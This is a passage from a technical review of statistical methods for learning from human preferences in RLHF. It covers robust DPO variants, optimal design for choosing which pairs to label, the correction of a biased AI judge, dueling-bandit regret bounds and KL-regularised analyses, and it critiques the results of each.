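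They also compared DRPO with seven variants of DPO, three of which (Dr. DPO, rDPO and cDPO) are designed to tolerate mislabelled pairs. The AlpacaEval column shows how often each method's HH-trained policy beat the model it started from, with an adjustment for length.

| Method | DRPO's win rate against it, TL;DR | Its win rate over the starting model, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% | 92.2% |
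| rDPO | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| DRPO | – | 86.4% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 85.1% |
| RSO | 69.5% | 80.6% |
| IPO | 98.5% | 78.3% |
| ORPO | 57.5% | 75.9% |
| CPO | 90.0% | 73.6% |

The TL;DR figures are all multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit a test on 200 prompts. If so, the standard error is about 3.5 points, and the narrowest win, over ORPO, is only two standard errors from a tie. The widest wins also need caution because the DPO variants mostly ran with default settings. The score of 98.5% against IPO, which targets the same win rate as DRPO, may reflect poor tuning more than a weak method. The judge was also instructed to prefer the shorter summary where both were clear.

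The AlpacaEval results are less favourable to DRPO. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so each score has a standard error of about one point. DRPO is level with rDPO and cDPO, and Dr. DPO scores well above all three. Xu and colleagues suggest that the HH labels contain random errors, which the robust variants model but DRPO's preference model does not. They suggest DRPO would probably improve with a preference model that did, but they did not test this. Double robustness would not correct such errors by itself, because an unbiased estimate of the preferences annotators recorded reproduces any mistakes in their labels.

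## Choosing which pairs of responses to label

VRPO and DRPO both start from comparisons that people have already labelled. Before collecting labels, a developer can also reduce variance by choosing which pairs annotators compare, because the covariance of the reward estimate depends on that choice.

### The information in one label

As in the derivation for VRPO, the gradient of the loss on one comparison is (p − Z)v, where v is the feature difference if the reward is linear. If the reward model is correct, the covariance of this gradient at the true θ is

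p(1 − p) vvᵀ,

because p(1 − p) is the variance of Z. This matrix is the Fisher information in one label. Information from independent labels adds up, so for n labels

I = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) vᵢvᵢᵀ and Var(θ̂) ≈ I⁻¹.

The annotators' answers don't appear in I, so a developer can estimate I before buying any labels, using a rough early reward model for the values of p.

If two pairs have the same feature difference, a near tie carries about 2.8 times as much information as a pair that people split 90–10 (0.25 versus 0.09). The label on the near tie is noisier, but the preference probability p responds more strongly to the reward there. Raising the reward difference by 0.1 moves p by 2.5 percentage points at a tie and by 0.9 points at 90–10. The information is the square of this response per unit of reward, divided by the label's variance, or [p(1 − p)]²/[p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p).

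The feature difference v matters just as much as doubt about the winner, so a good pair has a large v and still leaves some doubt. People are also evenly split between two almost identical responses, but v is then close to zero and the label gives almost no information. Suppose there is one feature and θ = 1, so that v is itself the reward difference. The information v²p(1 − p) is 0.06 at v = 0.5, 0.20 at v = 1, 0.44 at v = 2.4 and 0.17 at v = 5. It is highest at v = 2.4, where 92% of people prefer the same response.

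### Three design criteria

Since I is a matrix, a developer needs a rule for turning it into a single score.

| Design | Rule | What it makes small |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | maximise det(I) | volume of the confidence ellipsoid for θ |
| A-optimal | minimise trace(I⁻¹) | sum of the parameters' variances |
| Policy-weighted | minimise ½ trace(G·I⁻¹) | expected regret |

The third rule replaces the variance in the regret formula ½ trace(G·Var) with I⁻¹, where G is the policy curvature. The resulting score equals the regret to leading order, so the pairs that minimize the score also minimize the regret to that order. The D-optimal and A-optimal rules leave out G, so they can use labels to reduce errors that hardly affect the policy.

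Suppose half of all prompts have a pair that people split 75–25 and half have a pair that they split 95–5. Each group has its own reward gap to estimate, and τ = 0.5 as before. The three rules divide n labels differently:

| Design | Labels on 75–25 pairs | Labels on 95–5 pairs | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 50% | 50% | 0.54/n |
| A-optimal | 33% | 67% | 0.76/n |
| Policy-weighted | 74% | 26% | 0.44/n |

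The A-optimal design does worst because it puts most labels where the variance is largest, and errors there barely affect the policy. It also depends on the units of the features, since measuring length in words instead of characters changes which variance looks large. The other two designs don't depend on the units.

The policy-weighted design depends on τ and on the prompts the policy will receive. A developer who expects to reuse a reward model for several policies may prefer the D-optimal design, which isn't tuned to any of them.

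### The main methods

In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) apply D-optimal design to lists of responses that people score or rank. They solve a convex problem to find the share of queries each list should get, then sample lists in those proportions. They prove that the D-optimal shares also minimise the largest prediction variance across lists. For rankings, their matrix uses the feature differences without the factor p(1 − p). Developers can therefore compute the whole design before collecting any labels, but the design treats near ties the same as pairs with a near-certain winner.

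The gain over random sampling can be large when one question is unusual. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a set of two-item lists in which all but the last have identical features, and only the last contains a second feature. With 1,000 lists, uniform sampling gives the last list a thousandth of the queries, and the D-optimal design gives it half. Whether half is sensible depends on how often such questions come up. If the last list stands for one prompt in a thousand and the reward gaps are similar, the policy-weighted rule gives it about 3% of the queries.

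*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) chooses pairs one at a time. After each label, it refits θ and picks the prompt and pair whose reward difference has the largest estimated variance, vᵀH⁻¹v, where H is the information so far plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. Labeling a pair would raise log det(H) by log(1 + p(1 − p)vᵀH⁻¹v). The rule omits the candidate pair's own p(1 − p), so it may pick a pair whose winner is nearly certain.

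Das and colleagues prove that their method's suboptimality gap shrinks as labels accumulate, and that the gap can fail to shrink when prompts are chosen uniformly at random. In their counterexample, every prompt but one has the same feature difference between its two responses. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, there is at least a 98% chance that the learner never sees the odd prompt and that all the labels agree. The fitted reward then ranks the odd prompt's two responses in the wrong order, which leaves a gap of 9.2 on that prompt. But the theorem measures the gap on the worst prompt, and the average gap over all 10,000 prompts is 0.0009. The result is therefore a good reason to choose prompts actively if rare prompts are dangerous, and a weak one otherwise. Das and colleagues also report improvements over uniform sampling with GPT-2 on film reviews and with Gemma-2B on Anthropic's Helpful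 and Harmless data.

Neural reward models have too many parameters for an explicit information matrix. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) therefore apply the design criteria only to the final linear layer and treat the rest of the network as a fixed feature map. They report strong and stable results compared with other selection methods across several open models and datasets. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends this kind of selection as a principled alternative to heuristic rules. However, the features change whenever the developer retrains the whole network, so labels that were informative about the old final layer may be less informative about the new one.

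Shen and colleagues also found that labels are more informative when annotators can compare responses to different prompts, which gives a wider choice of feature differences. But this requires rewards to be on a common scale across prompts, which is unnecessary for Bradley–Terry comparisons within a prompt or for the policy. It is also unclear how an annotator should compare a good recipe with a good proof.

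If annotators rank four responses out of 100, there are 3.9 million possible sets to choose from. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the D-optimal criterion but examines only a random sample of these sets at each optimisation step. For leaderboards, *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* derives a labelling policy that makes the confidence intervals around the models' scores as narrow as the budget allows.

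### New pairs or repeated labels?

Mukherjee and colleagues prove that there is an optimal design with at most d(d + 1)/2 distinct lists, where d is the number of features. With 10 features the limit is 55 lists, so a developer with 1,000 queries would repeat the same questions many times. This repetition does not reduce precision if the reward model is correct and each label comes from a different annotator, because label noise is then the only noise in the gradient.

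Under misspecification, new pairs are better than repeats, as they were for the win rate. In the earlier reward model that used only length, the variance of one label was 0.0225 between pairs plus 0.165 within pairs. One label on each of 1,000 pairs gives the estimated preference probability a variance of

(0.0225 + 0.165)/1,000 = 0.000188.

Four labels on each of 250 pairs give

(0.0225 + 0.165/4)/250 = 0.000255,

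which is 36% higher for the same number of labels.

Repetition is still worthwhile when a new pair is expensive to prepare, for example because an expert has to write the prompt or an annotator has to read two long reports. If preparing a pair costs c times as much as a label, the best number of labels per pair is about

√(c × within-pair variance/between-pair variance).

Here the square root is 2.7 for c = 1. For the same money, three labels per pair then give a variance 17% lower than one label does, and two labels give a lower variance than one whenever c exceeds 0.27.

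Repeated labels also help measure the noise. With one label per pair, separating disagreement between people from differences between pairs requires a model. With two labels per pair from different people, the within-pair variance is half the share of pairs on which they disagree. In the length example, they would disagree on 33% of pairs. A few hundred double-labelled pairs are enough for a rough estimate, and the rest of the budget can go to new pairs.

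Unlike repetition, choosing pairs selectively can shift a misspecified model's estimate, because the model's best fit depends on the mix of pairs. In the length example, if an AI judge picked only the pairs that people split 60–40, because they are closer to ties, the length model would fit 60% instead of 75%, however many labels it got. Weighting each label by how much the selection under-represents its pair would correct this but increase the variance. The correction works only if every pair had some chance of selection, which a rule that always takes the highest-scoring pairs doesn't ensure.

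### Choosing pairs for a biased judge

A developer who wants an AI judge to supply most of the labels might first calibrate it on a sample of human ones. Du and colleagues show that the judge's errors can cancel out on that sample but not on the pairs the developer then selects. In one of their examples, three kinds of pair have feature differences of 3, 2 and −1. People are indifferent between the two responses in each kind, but the judge picks the first 60% of the time. If the three kinds make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the data, the judge's errors cancel in the reward gradient: 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.4 − 0.7) = 0. If the developer selects equal numbers of each kind, the errors no longer cancel, and a reward fitted to the judge's labels would be 0.115 too high.

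Their method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), estimates the human reward and the judge's bias together. Statisticians call a quantity a nuisance parameter if they have to estimate it but don't want it for its own sake, and here it is the bias. The two models are

- people: P = σ(vᵀθ);
- judge: q = σ(vᵀθ + wᵀa).

The vector w describes features of the pair, such as order or length, to which the judge may react differently from people, and a is the unknown strength of each reaction. People label a fixed sample, and NAOD chooses the pairs for the judge to label.

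Let ξᵢ be the share of the judge's labels that go to pair i, tᵢ = qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), κ the number of human labels per judge label, and H_c the average information in a human label. The joint information matrix has three distinct blocks:

- about the reward, A = κH_c + Σ ξᵢtᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ;
- about the bias, D = Σ ξᵢtᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ;
- shared between them, C = Σ ξᵢtᵢvᵢwᵢᵀ.

The information about θ that remains after estimating the bias is the Schur complement

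I_eff = A − CD⁻¹Cᵀ.

The subtracted term is the part of the apparent reward information that a change in the bias could equally well explain. If w = v, the judge's labels reveal only the sum θ + a, and everything known about θ alone comes from the human labels. NAOD chooses the shares ξ that minimise

Φ = ½ trace(G·I_eff⁻¹).

An example in Du and colleagues' appendix illustrates the adjustment. It has two kinds of pair, both tied, and one human label for each judge label. The first kind has v = 4 and w = 2, and the second has v = 2 and w = −4. The human labels contribute information of 2.5. A matched design, which Du and colleagues call Target-info, minimises the same expression with A in place of I_eff.

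| Design | Share on first kind | Apparent judge information | Lost to bias | Total effective information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-info | 100% | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| NAOD | 67% | 3 | 0.22 | 5.28 |

For pairs of the first kind, v is always twice w, so labels on these pairs alone can't show whether the judge's choices reflect better responses or the judge's bias. The matched design therefore gets no usable information from the judge. For pairs of the second kind, v and w have opposite signs, so labeling both kinds separates reward from bias and cuts the expected regret by more than half.

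### The bound on policy risk

Du and colleagues prove that Φ/n is the best attainable regret for a given choice of pairs, where n is the number of judge labels. A lower bound at a single parameter value would be useless, because an estimator that always returned that value would have no regret there. They therefore take the worst case over all values of θ and a within a distance c/√n of a given point. For any estimator T,

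lim (c → ∞) lim inf (n → ∞) inf_T sup n·E[regret of T] ≥ Φ.

The supremum is over that region, which shrinks as labels accumulate, so the bound is of order 1/n instead of the global worst-case rate of √(d/n).

A three-stage estimator reaches the bound. It fits θ to the human labels alone, then fits a to the judge's labels with θ held fixed, then takes one Newton step on the joint likelihood, keeping the result within preset limits. The theorem assumes that both models are correct, the number of parameters is fixed, the number of human labels grows in proportion to the number of judge labels, and w is known.

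To choose B pairs from a large pool, Du and colleagues use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm:

1. Give each candidate a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to B.
2. Calculate how fast Φ would fall if each candidate's weight rose.
3. Move all the weights part of the way towards the B candidates with the steepest falls, choosing the step that lowers Φ most.
4. Repeat until the possible improvement is negligible.
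5. Keep the B candidates with the largest weights, and swap pairs in and out while that lowers Φ.

The problem is convex before the rounding in step 5, so the algorithm can calculate how far the final set could be from the best one. The values of p, q and G come from earlier data, and the algorithm selects all the pairs before the judge labels any.

### The test on Chatbot Arena

Du and colleagues tested NAOD on 49,635 archived comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with 17 judges, 15 combinations of human and judge budgets, and 15 random splits of the data. The budgets ranged from 32 to 512 human labels and from 256 to 1,024 judge labels. They described each pair by two reward features and two bias features for each judge. Proxy regret is the regret of the policy that the fitted reward implies, measured against a reward fitted to 8,575 separate human labels.

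| Method | Proxy regret (× 10⁻³) | Accuracy on held-out human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Most uncertain pairs | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random pairs | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Target-info | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD's mean regret was 29.1% lower than that of the matched design, and it was lower in 14 of the 15 splits. It was 18.9% lower than that of the D-optimal design, but this advantage disappeared when the judge supplied 1,024 labels and people supplied at least 256. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes was much worse than choosing at random, as one would expect if many near ties involve similar responses. Policy weighting without the bias adjustment did slightly worse than the D-optimal design.

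NAOD beat random selection by only 0.05 percentage points at predicting people's choices, with a confidence interval that includes zero. No language model was trained on the fitted rewards, so the effect on actual responses is unknown. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they were calculated as if the 15 splits were independent, although the splits reuse the same archive.

Three of the 17 judges, Llama-3-8B without instruction tuning and two Dolphin models, account for 64% of NAOD's total gain over the matched design. For these three, the matched design chose pairs on which reward and bias were almost impossible to separate. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, where they were easier to separate, NAOD brought no gain. All the judges are open models from 2023 and 2024, and NAOD might have less to correct with a stronger judge.

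### When the judge's bias is learned badly

In practice a developer has to learn w from earlier pairs that both people and the judge have labelled. With m such pairs, Du and colleagues show that the expected regret is approximately

Φ/n + C_P/m,

where C_P measures how strongly errors in w affect the policy. Both Φ and C_P depend on the chosen pairs. NAOD minimises only Φ, so it can choose pairs that are excellent if w is right and unusually sensitive if it is wrong.

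They found this reversal in a simulation with 960 human and 960 judge labels. With the true w, n times the regret is 0.43 for NAOD and 1.14 for the matched design. With a learned w, the difference depended on the amount of earlier data:

| Earlier pairs per judge label | NAOD minus matched design | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | +1.59 | 1.12 to 2.05 |
| 1/2 | +0.77 | 0.38 to 1.17 |
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.24 to 0.16 |
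| 2 | −0.45 | −0.54 to −0.35 |

NAOD was clearly better only when there were twice as many earlier pairs as judge labels, and it was clearly worse with little earlier data. The Chatbot Arena test had at least eight earlier pairs per judge label, a ratio far more favourable to NAOD. A developer who had 8,575 human labels on the current task could fit the reward to them directly, as Du and colleagues did to define zero regret. NAOD therefore makes most sense when a judge's bias is already known from another project and carries over to the new one.

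Ignoring the bias is even worse. In another simulation, with 3,840 judge labels, leaving out the bias term increased regret about 40-fold, while adding one unnecessary term increased it by 9%.

### Dividing a budget between direct labels and preferences

Developers can also choose what kind of judgment to buy. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers items for which two AI models have each guessed a true value. In content moderation, for example, two models might estimate how harmful a post is. For a price of 1, a moderator says which guess is closer. For a higher price ρ, the moderator investigates and gives the true value, which also shows which guess was closer. The aim is to estimate a summary of the true values, such as an average or a regression coefficient.

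How much each kind of label helps depends on how well it predicts an item's influence on the estimate. Let e₁ be the variance of that influence when the true value is known, e₂ the part that the preference and the AI guesses together predict, and e₃ the part that the guesses predict alone. If N₁ items have direct labels and N₂ items have at least a preference, the smallest attainable variance is

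(e₁ − e₂)/N₁ + (e₂ − e₃)/N₂,

plus a term that depends only on the total number of items. Without direct labels the first term is infinite, so preferences can't replace them entirely unless they carry all the same information. Dong and colleagues prove that preferences belong in the best mix if

ρ > (e₁ − e₃)/(e₂ − e₃).

Suppose e₁ = 1, e₂ = 0.55 and e₃ = 0.40. The threshold is 0.60/0.15 = 4, so preferences are worth buying once a direct label costs more than four times as much. Minimising the variance for a fixed budget then gives the best split:

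| Price of a direct label | Budget | Best mix | Variance compared with direct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 93 direct, 68 preferences | 4% lower |
| 100 | 10,000 | 95 direct, 453 preferences | 17% lower |

Even at the higher price, 95% of the money goes to direct labels. The reduction can't exceed 25% here, however cheap preferences become, because preferences don't affect the first term.

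Dong and colleagues' method estimates these quantities from a pilot sample and can choose which kind of label each item gets. They tested it on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness, with guesses from two language models. The method gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on direct ratings, and the intervals still contained the target about 90% of the time, as intended. But they computed the preferences from the human ratings instead of asking people to compare the guesses, so the test left out the mistakes people make in comparisons.

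The result doesn't carry over directly to reward learning. A preference here is a judgment about which guess is closer to a well-defined truth, whereas in RLHF the developer wants to learn people's preferences themselves. To divide a reward-modelling budget between numerical ratings and comparisons, a developer would need a model of how the two relate, including how annotators differ in their use of the rating scale.

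## Weighting noisy comparisons when learning online

Showing poor responses to paid annotators only takes up their time, but when an assistant learns from its users, every comparison puts two responses in front of someone who wanted a good answer. Researchers model this conflict between learning and serving users as a contextual dueling bandit, and have proved bounds on its cumulative regret that shrink when the labels are less noisy.

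### One round of a dueling bandit

In round t the learner sees a prompt and a list of candidate responses, each with a known feature vector φ. It picks two, shows them, and observes which one the user prefers. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, the first wins with probability σ(vᵀθ*), where v is again the feature difference. The learner then pays the average regret of the two responses,

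regret in round t = r_best − ½(r₁ + r₂).

If two responses have rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, showing both incurs an average regret of 0.4 per response. Showing the better one twice incurs no regret, but the label is then uniformly random and carries no information.

Online RLHF has the same cycle of prompt, two responses, choice and update as the model, but differs from it in several ways. The candidates are all the texts a language model could write, and their features change whenever the developer retrains the network. Developers update in large batches instead of after each label, and most users never give a label. If paid annotators make the comparisons, cumulative regret is also the wrong measure, since only the final policy's suboptimality gap affects users.

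### The variance-aware algorithm

*Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Di, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proposes an algorithm called VACDB, which sorts its labels into layers ℓ = 1, 2, 3, .... Each layer has its own data, estimate θ̂ and information matrix Σ. In a given layer, a pair with feature difference v has uncertainty u = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), which is large if the layer has few labels on similar feature differences. Each layer allows half the uncertainty of the one before.

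In every round the algorithm starts at layer 1 with all the candidates and repeats these checks until it has picked a pair:

1. If every remaining pair has an uncertainty of at most T^(−3/2), where T is the total number of rounds, show the pair with the highest estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty. Don't use the label.
2. Otherwise, if every pair has u ≤ 2^(−ℓ), drop the candidates whose estimated reward is more than 2^(−ℓ)β below the highest, and move to the next layer.
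3. Otherwise, show a pair with u > 2^(−ℓ), add its label to this layer's data, and refit θ̂.

The threshold in step 1 is so small (one in a million for 10,000 rounds) that in practice the algorithm stops exploring only when one candidate is left or the remaining candidates are nearly identical.

The refit in step 3 is a regularised maximum-likelihood fit in which each label has weight w², with w = 2^(−ℓ)/u. In layer 3, where the limit is 0.125, a pair with u = 0.5 gets a weight of 1/16. This stops a single label in a barely explored direction from dominating the layer's estimate. The weight depends on the features, not on the label's noise.

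Label noise enters through β, the radius of the confidence set around θ̂. Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms,

β ≈ (2^(−ℓ)/κ) × √(Σ w²(Z − p̂)²),

where p̂ is the fitted preference probability and κ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward differences. The squared residual (Z − p̂)² averages about 0.25 for ties and 0.09 for pairs that people split 90–10. Cleaner labels therefore give a smaller radius, and the algorithm can drop poor candidates sooner.

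### From √T to the sum of the variances

The label in round t has variance σ_t² = P(1 − P). The regret bound follows from two facts about each layer.

- A layer can collect at most about 4^ℓ × d labels, where d is the number of features, because each one reduces the uncertainty that remains.
- Every candidate that reaches the layer has a reward within a small multiple of 2^(−ℓ)β of the best.

Multiplying the two gives a regret of order d × 2^ℓ × β. The factor 2^ℓ cancels the 2^(−ℓ) in β, and summing over the layers gives

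regret ≲ (d/κ)√(Σσ_t²) + d(L²/κ² + 1/κ),

where L is the largest slope. (The theorem in the main text prints the second term under the root, but the proof has it outside.) An analysis that ignores the variance replaces every σ_t² with a constant and gets a first term of order d√T.

Take 10 features and 10,000 rounds, and leave out κ, logarithms and the second term for now.

| Sequence of comparisons | σ_t² | Σσ_t² | d√T | d√(Σσ_t²) |
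|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: people split 50–50 every time | 0.25 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Easy: people split 99–1 every time | 0.0099 | 99 | 1,000 | 100 |

The bound for the easy sequence is a fifth of the bound for the hard one.

### Successful learners compare near ties

No good learner could produce that easy sequence. A 99–1 split means a reward difference of 4.6, so each round adds at least 2.3 to the regret, and 10,000 rounds add at least 23,000.

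This conflict is general. Showing two responses whose rewards differ by g costs at least g/2, so a learner with low regret must mostly show pairs with small differences, and small differences make for noisy labels. Under Bradley–Terry the variance is ¼[1 − tanh²(g/2)], which is never below ¼ − 0.073g. Adding over the rounds gives

Σσ_t² ≥ T/4 − 0.15 × (cumulative regret).

If the regret over 10,000 rounds is 500, the variances of the comparisons sum to at least 2,425 out of a possible 2,500, and the variance-aware bound is 492 instead of 500. As the learner's regret falls, its bound gets closer to the one for pure coin flips.

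Di and colleagues partly answer this objection. They point out that the rounds after exploration add almost nothing to the regret, and that exploration only ever compares two different responses. Their proof needs only the variances of the explored rounds, so it can leave out the coin flips that occur once the algorithm compares the best response with itself.

The gain that remains depends on how far the best response is ahead of the runner-up.

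| People who prefer the best response to the runner-up | Reward gap | σ_t² | First term, compared with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 | 0.2475 | 0.5% lower |
| 75% | 1.1 | 0.1875 | 13% lower |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.09 | 40% lower |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 80% lower |

Close pairs also take many more labels to resolve. Estimating a reward gap with a standard error of half the gap takes about 400 labels on a 55–45 pair and 9 on a 90–10 pair. A learner that faced one of each would spend 98% of its exploration on the close pair, and the overall gain would be about 1%.

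The factor 1/κ weakens the result further. The slope of the sigmoid at any reward difference equals the variance of the label there, so κ can't be larger than any σ_t². The first term of the bound is therefore at least

(d/κ)√(κT) = d√(T/κ) ≥ 2d√T,

and 2d√T is its value when every possible comparison is a tie. If 99–1 pairs are possible, then 1/κ is 101 instead of 4, and even the easy sequence has a first term five times as large as the hard sequence would have with κ = ¼. Lower variance improves the bound only in comparison with other bounds that contain the same 1/κ. Di and colleagues mention noiseless comparisons as an extreme case with regret of order d, but noiseless labels would need a sigmoid that jumps from 0 to 1, which their own assumption about the slope rules out.

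In their simulations, with 5 features, 32 candidates and 4,000 rounds, VACDB had lower average regret than three algorithms that ignore variance. It's unclear how much of this came from measuring the variance. The rule for β uses the residuals only from layer 7 upwards at the earliest and assumes a variance of 1 below that, yet four layers were enough to eliminate every inferior candidate. The experiments used a tuned radius for every algorithm. Scaling up θ*, which lowers the label variance, also reduced VACDB's regret. But it widens the reward gaps too, which should help any algorithm, and they report this test only for VACDB. On comparisons fitted to crowdworkers' judgments of which of two historical events came first, VACDB overtook one of the older algorithms after about 2,500 rounds.

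### Should noisy labels count for less?

Statisticians weight a measurement with additive noise by the inverse of its noise variance. This can be wrong for preferences, because near ties produce the noisiest labels but also, for a given feature difference, the most informative ones.

Under Bradley–Terry, comparisons are noisiest at a tie, but the preference probability also rises fastest with the reward difference there, which more than makes up for the extra noise. Ordinary maximum likelihood already takes this into account and needs no extra weights. Down-weighting noisy comparisons would make sense if the preference probability rose linearly with the reward difference.

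In *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, Park and Paik (2025) divide each label's loss by its estimated variance, with a floor to keep the weights finite. They describe this as filtering out uncertain observations from close pairs. They also note that for Bradley–Terry the variance is proportional to the Fisher information, so their weights are largest where a label reveals least about the reward difference.

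Weighting can make the estimate less precise. Suppose there is a single parameter θ = ln 3, and v is 1 on half the pairs and 3 on the other half, so that people split 75–25 and 96–4. Unweighted maximum likelihood estimates θ with variance 4.0/n. With inverse-variance weights, the sandwich formula gives a variance of 5.3/n, a third more. The weights make the noise easier to control in a proof, but under a correct model they can't make the large-sample estimate more precise.

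### The neural version

Oh and colleagues replace the fixed features with a neural network. They retrain the network as labels arrive but calculate uncertainty from its last layer only, which takes much less computation than using all the parameters. They combine this with three ways of choosing the pair and two ways of exploring: adding a bonus for uncertainty or drawing random rewards from a distribution around the estimate.

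Their bound is of order

d√(Σσ_t²) + √(dT).

The second term doesn't shrink with the variance. In the example with 10 features and 10,000 rounds, it is 316 for both sequences, so the totals are 816 for the hard sequence and 416 for the easy one. The easy sequence's total is therefore about half the hard one's, although its first term is only a fifth as large.

The theorem also requires the true reward to be linear in some set of d features, and the network's width to be at least of order T⁶. Earlier work on neural dueling bandits needed T¹⁴, but even T⁶ is 10²⁴ at T = 10,000 rounds, so the result can't explain how any real network behaves. The evidence for practical use comes from experiments, in which Oh and colleagues report lower regret than existing dueling-bandit methods on both synthetic and real data.

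### Asking for labels only when unsure

An online learner can also save labels by requesting them selectively. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) analyse the APPO algorithm, which requests a label only if the uncertainty u of the chosen pair is above a threshold Γ. They assume that on every prompt, every suboptimal response is worse than the best by at least Δ.

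If Γ is small enough, any response that the algorithm picks without asking has a reward less than Δ below the best. No inferior response is that close, so the pick must be the best, and these rounds cost nothing. All the regret comes from the rounds with a query, and their number is limited because each query reduces the remaining uncertainty. Up to logarithms,

queries ≲ d²/Δ² and regret ≲ d²/Δ,

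however many rounds follow. With 10 features and Δ = 0.5, this means about 400 queries and a regret of 200, compared with 1,000 for d√T at 10,000 rounds. With Δ = 0.05, the figures are 40,000 queries and a regret of 2,000, so the guarantee is useless at that horizon. Language models often produce two responses that are nearly equally good, so Δ over all prompts is likely to be tiny. The algorithm also has to know Δ in advance.

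The regret here counts only the first response, whereas Di and colleagues count both. APPO draws the second one uniformly at random, so users would often see poor responses if it were shown every time. A system could show a single response whenever it doesn't need a label.

For language models, Ji and colleagues use ADPO, a simpler method based on DPO. If the current policy's implied rewards for the two responses differ by less than 1.5, ADPO collects a human label. Otherwise it trains on its own prediction as a pseudo-label. (The paper's formula reverses the two cases.) The theorem doesn't cover ADPO, because ADPO selects comparisons by how close the predicted rewards are rather than by how uncertain the reward is. If the policy confidently prefers the wrong response, ADPO trains on that error without collecting a human label.

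They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a dataset of 62,000 comparisons and tested it on six benchmarks.

| Training | Labels used | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 40.36 | 27.90 | 60.10 | 57.29 |
| DPO | 62,000 | 41.88 | 29.72 | 60.22 | 58.66 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 43,000 | 41.79 | 28.81 | 59.99 | 58.50 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 45.52 | 28.51 | 58.89 | 59.01 |

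ADPO averages 0.35 points higher than DPO across six benchmarks, with about half the labels. The gain comes entirely from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO averages 0.31 points lower than DPO. Without pseudo-labels, selective asking did slightly worse than DPO at all three thresholds tested, so the advantage seems to come from the pseudo-labels. None of the benchmarks measures whether people prefer the responses.

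A fixed gap between options can also produce logarithmic regret. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) compare actions until one is the clear winner and then commit to it. The number of comparisons needed to limit the chance of a wrong choice to 1/T grows only as log T. Their annotator compares batches of outcomes and always picks the batch with the higher average reward.

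### Logarithmic regret from the KL penalty

A KL penalty gives logarithmic regret without requiring a minimum gap. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, measure regret on the objective that includes the penalty. After each round, their algorithm fits a reward r̂ and adds a bonus b that is large for unfamiliar responses. It then uses the policy that maximises this objective with r̂ + b as the reward. With high probability, r̂ + b is optimistic, meaning it is at least the true reward for every response.

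Earlier analyses dropped the KL term at this point and bounded the regret of a round by 2b, averaged over the policy's responses. Keeping the term gives a bound of

(1/τ) E[(r̂ + b − r*)²] ≤ (4/τ) E[b²],

where τ is the weight of the penalty. This is the quadratic relation between reward error and regret from the offline analysis, with one addition. Because the estimate is optimistic, the average is over responses from the policy that the learner is actually running. Those are the responses it collects feedback on, so the proof doesn't need to assume that the reference policy covers everything.

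The bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√t. Over 10,000 rounds, the sum of 1/√t is about 200, while the sum of 1/t is 9.8. This is how √T turns into log T. The full bound is

regret ≲ (1/τ) × d_R × log(N·T),

where N is the number of reward functions under consideration and d_R, the eluder dimension, measures how often new responses can still surprise the learner. For linear rewards d_R is about d times a logarithm.

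Lower label variance reduces regret by shrinking the reward error, while the KL term reduces the regret that a given small error causes, because the policy shifts its probabilities slightly instead of switching to a different response. With τ = 0.5, a bonus of 0.1 adds at most 0.08 to the regret, compared with 0.2 without the KL term, and a bonus of 0.01 adds at most 0.0008, compared with 0.02. This theorem assumes noise of a fixed scale, so its bound contains no σ_t² and wouldn't shrink if the labels were cleaner.

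Some of the improvement comes from changing the target to regularised regret, which leaves out the reward that the best regularised policy gives up. That loss was 0.11 per round in the earlier 75–25 example, or 1,100 over 10,000 rounds. A developer who cares only about reward could lower τ to reduce the loss, but the bound grows as 1/τ, and choosing τ to minimise the sum of the two brings the rate back to about √T.

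The theorem also assumes that the learner sees a noisy numerical reward for one response. Zhao and colleagues state that the result extends readily to preferences, but don't prove it. An earlier paper by the same group, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, does treat preferences. It needs the reference policy to cover all the relevant responses. Given that, a two-stage method reaches a regularised gap of ε with a number of labels of order

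max(D²/τ², 1/(τε)) × log N,

where D measures how poor the coverage is. Poor coverage adds a fixed initial cost here instead of multiplying the whole number.

### Lower bounds and the slope of the sigmoid

For numerical rewards, Zhao and colleagues also prove in the 2024 paper that no algorithm can reach a small ε on every problem with fewer than about

min(1/(τε), 1/ε²) × log N

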